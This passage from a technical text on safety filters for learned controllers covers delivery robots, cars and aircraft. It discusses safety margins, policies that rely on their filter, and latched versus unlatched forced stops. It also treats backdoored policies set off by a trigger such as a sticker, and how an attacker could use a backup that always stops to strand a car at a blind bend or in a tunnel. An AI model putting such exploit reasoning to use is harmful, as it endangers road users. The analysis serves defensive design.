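A shield with safety margins is no longer perfect, and performance can then drop suddenly. Suppose the delivery robot is 60 centimetres wide and has to go through a 90-centimetre doorway, which leaves 15 centimetres on each side. With a sensor margin of 10 centimetres it gets through, but more slowly. With a margin of 20 centimetres it never makes the delivery, however much it is trained.

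A defender who buys a finished policy usually doesn't meet the condition on training either, because the policy learned without the filter. This mismatch can lower task success, as it may have done for the AEGIS filter on long tasks. The supplier could train the policy with the buyer's filter in place, but then an attacker at the supplier would learn which commands the filter allows.

As with shields, a policy trained behind a filter may rely on it constantly, which makes intervention rates harder to interpret. When Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum on the backup's corrections, without penalising the unsafe proposals, every controller issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, on average within about 15 steps. Controllers trained with penalties issued none. Engineers who want to count interventions, or use them as a warning sign, should penalise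 them in training, even if this slightly lowers reward.

### What a permissive filter gives an attacker

Loosening a filter to permit more trajectories can only raise the best performance of a clean policy and the residual harm R, because in both cases the policy has more options to choose from. A theorem about reward gives no information about the increase in R.

In the table of margins, the delivery robot could approach the obstacle at 2 m/s with no worst-case assumptions and at 0.73 m/s with all four. If it weighs 50 kg, its kinetic energy is 100 joules at the higher speed and 13 joules at the lower. Both settings are equally safe against the collision in the specification, but if a child steps out of a doorway that the model omits, the faster robot hits the child with more than seven times the energy. The margins thus provide some protection against hazards that nobody listed.

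The two effects need not be the same size, however. A clean delivery robot never has to reverse at full speed, drive fast at night on an empty pavement beside a canal, or spin on the spot. Rules against these actions remove trajectories that no good plan uses, so they reduce R without affecting deliveries. Engineers can look for such rules by recording what the policy does in ordinary service and restricting what it never needs. The recordings must cover rare but legitimate manoeuvres, such as backing away from a reversing lorry, or the new rules will block them when the robot needs them.

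Limits can also depend on where the robot is. It might use the larger margins near schools and the smaller ones in a fenced yard, much as F-16 pilots choose a mode for low flying. The robot then has to rely on a map or a person to identify the place.

### Forced stops

A triggered policy may keep issuing unsafe commands while the trigger is in view or until someone restarts the software. If the layer uses a latched rule, the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a human reset, whereas an unlatched rule returns control to the policy as soon as the state is safe again.

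A persistent attacker can bring the machine to a halt under either rule. If the backup brakes to a stop and stays latched, the robot stays where the sticker was. If the layer is an unlatched barrier filter, the policy pushes the robot toward the edge of the safe set, where it creeps forward and stops. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so an unlatched layer would let the policy put passengers through repeated dives, recovering the aircraft each time.

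Latching ends this cycle, but it can turn a needless intervention into a stranded car. If 1,000 cars each drive 100 kilometres a day, with one needless intervention per 10,000 kilometres, a layer that latches at the first intervention strands ten cars every day. A layer could instead latch only when a second intervention follows within a minute. At 50 km/h, a car covers 0.83 kilometres in that minute, so the chance of another needless intervention is about 1 in 12,000, and the fleet would strand about one car every 3.3 years. This layer would still latch within seconds if the policy kept repeating the unsafe command.

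That figure assumes needless interventions are independent, which is optimistic because fog or a badly mapped junction causes several in a row. A policy trained to rely on its filter would trigger the rule constantly. Engineers can still tune the rule freely to suit the service, since the layer checks every command whether or not it has latched.

A forced stop can itself injure people. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, one second apart, and the safety layer in the front car brakes at 6 m/s². The driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The rear car hits the front one about four seconds after the front car starts braking, at a relative speed of 9 m/s. If the front car had slowed at 2 m/s², the driver behind could easily have avoided the collision. A safety layer that stops the car only because the policy may be unreliable, with no obstacle ahead, should therefore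 brake gently and reserve full braking for a real hazard.

A car stopped in its lane is still in danger. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who notices it from 100 metres away covers 45 metres before braking. Braking at 6 m/s² over the remaining 55 metres, the driver hits the car at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). An attacker who knows that the backup always stops in the lane can use the sticker's position to choose where the car stops, for example just beyond a blind bend or inside a tunnel.

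A better backup would drive on slowly and pull over, but it would have to find the edge of the road, check that the shoulder is free and merge across other lanes without the policy's help. This brings back many of the perception and planning problems that engineers wanted a learned policy to solve, and each added function is more software to verify. An intermediate design follows the current lane at low speed, using a stored map and its own distance sensor, until it reaches a place that engineers have marked as suitable for stopping. It still has to stop if the lane is blocked, but an attacker can no longer force a stop wherever they like on the route.
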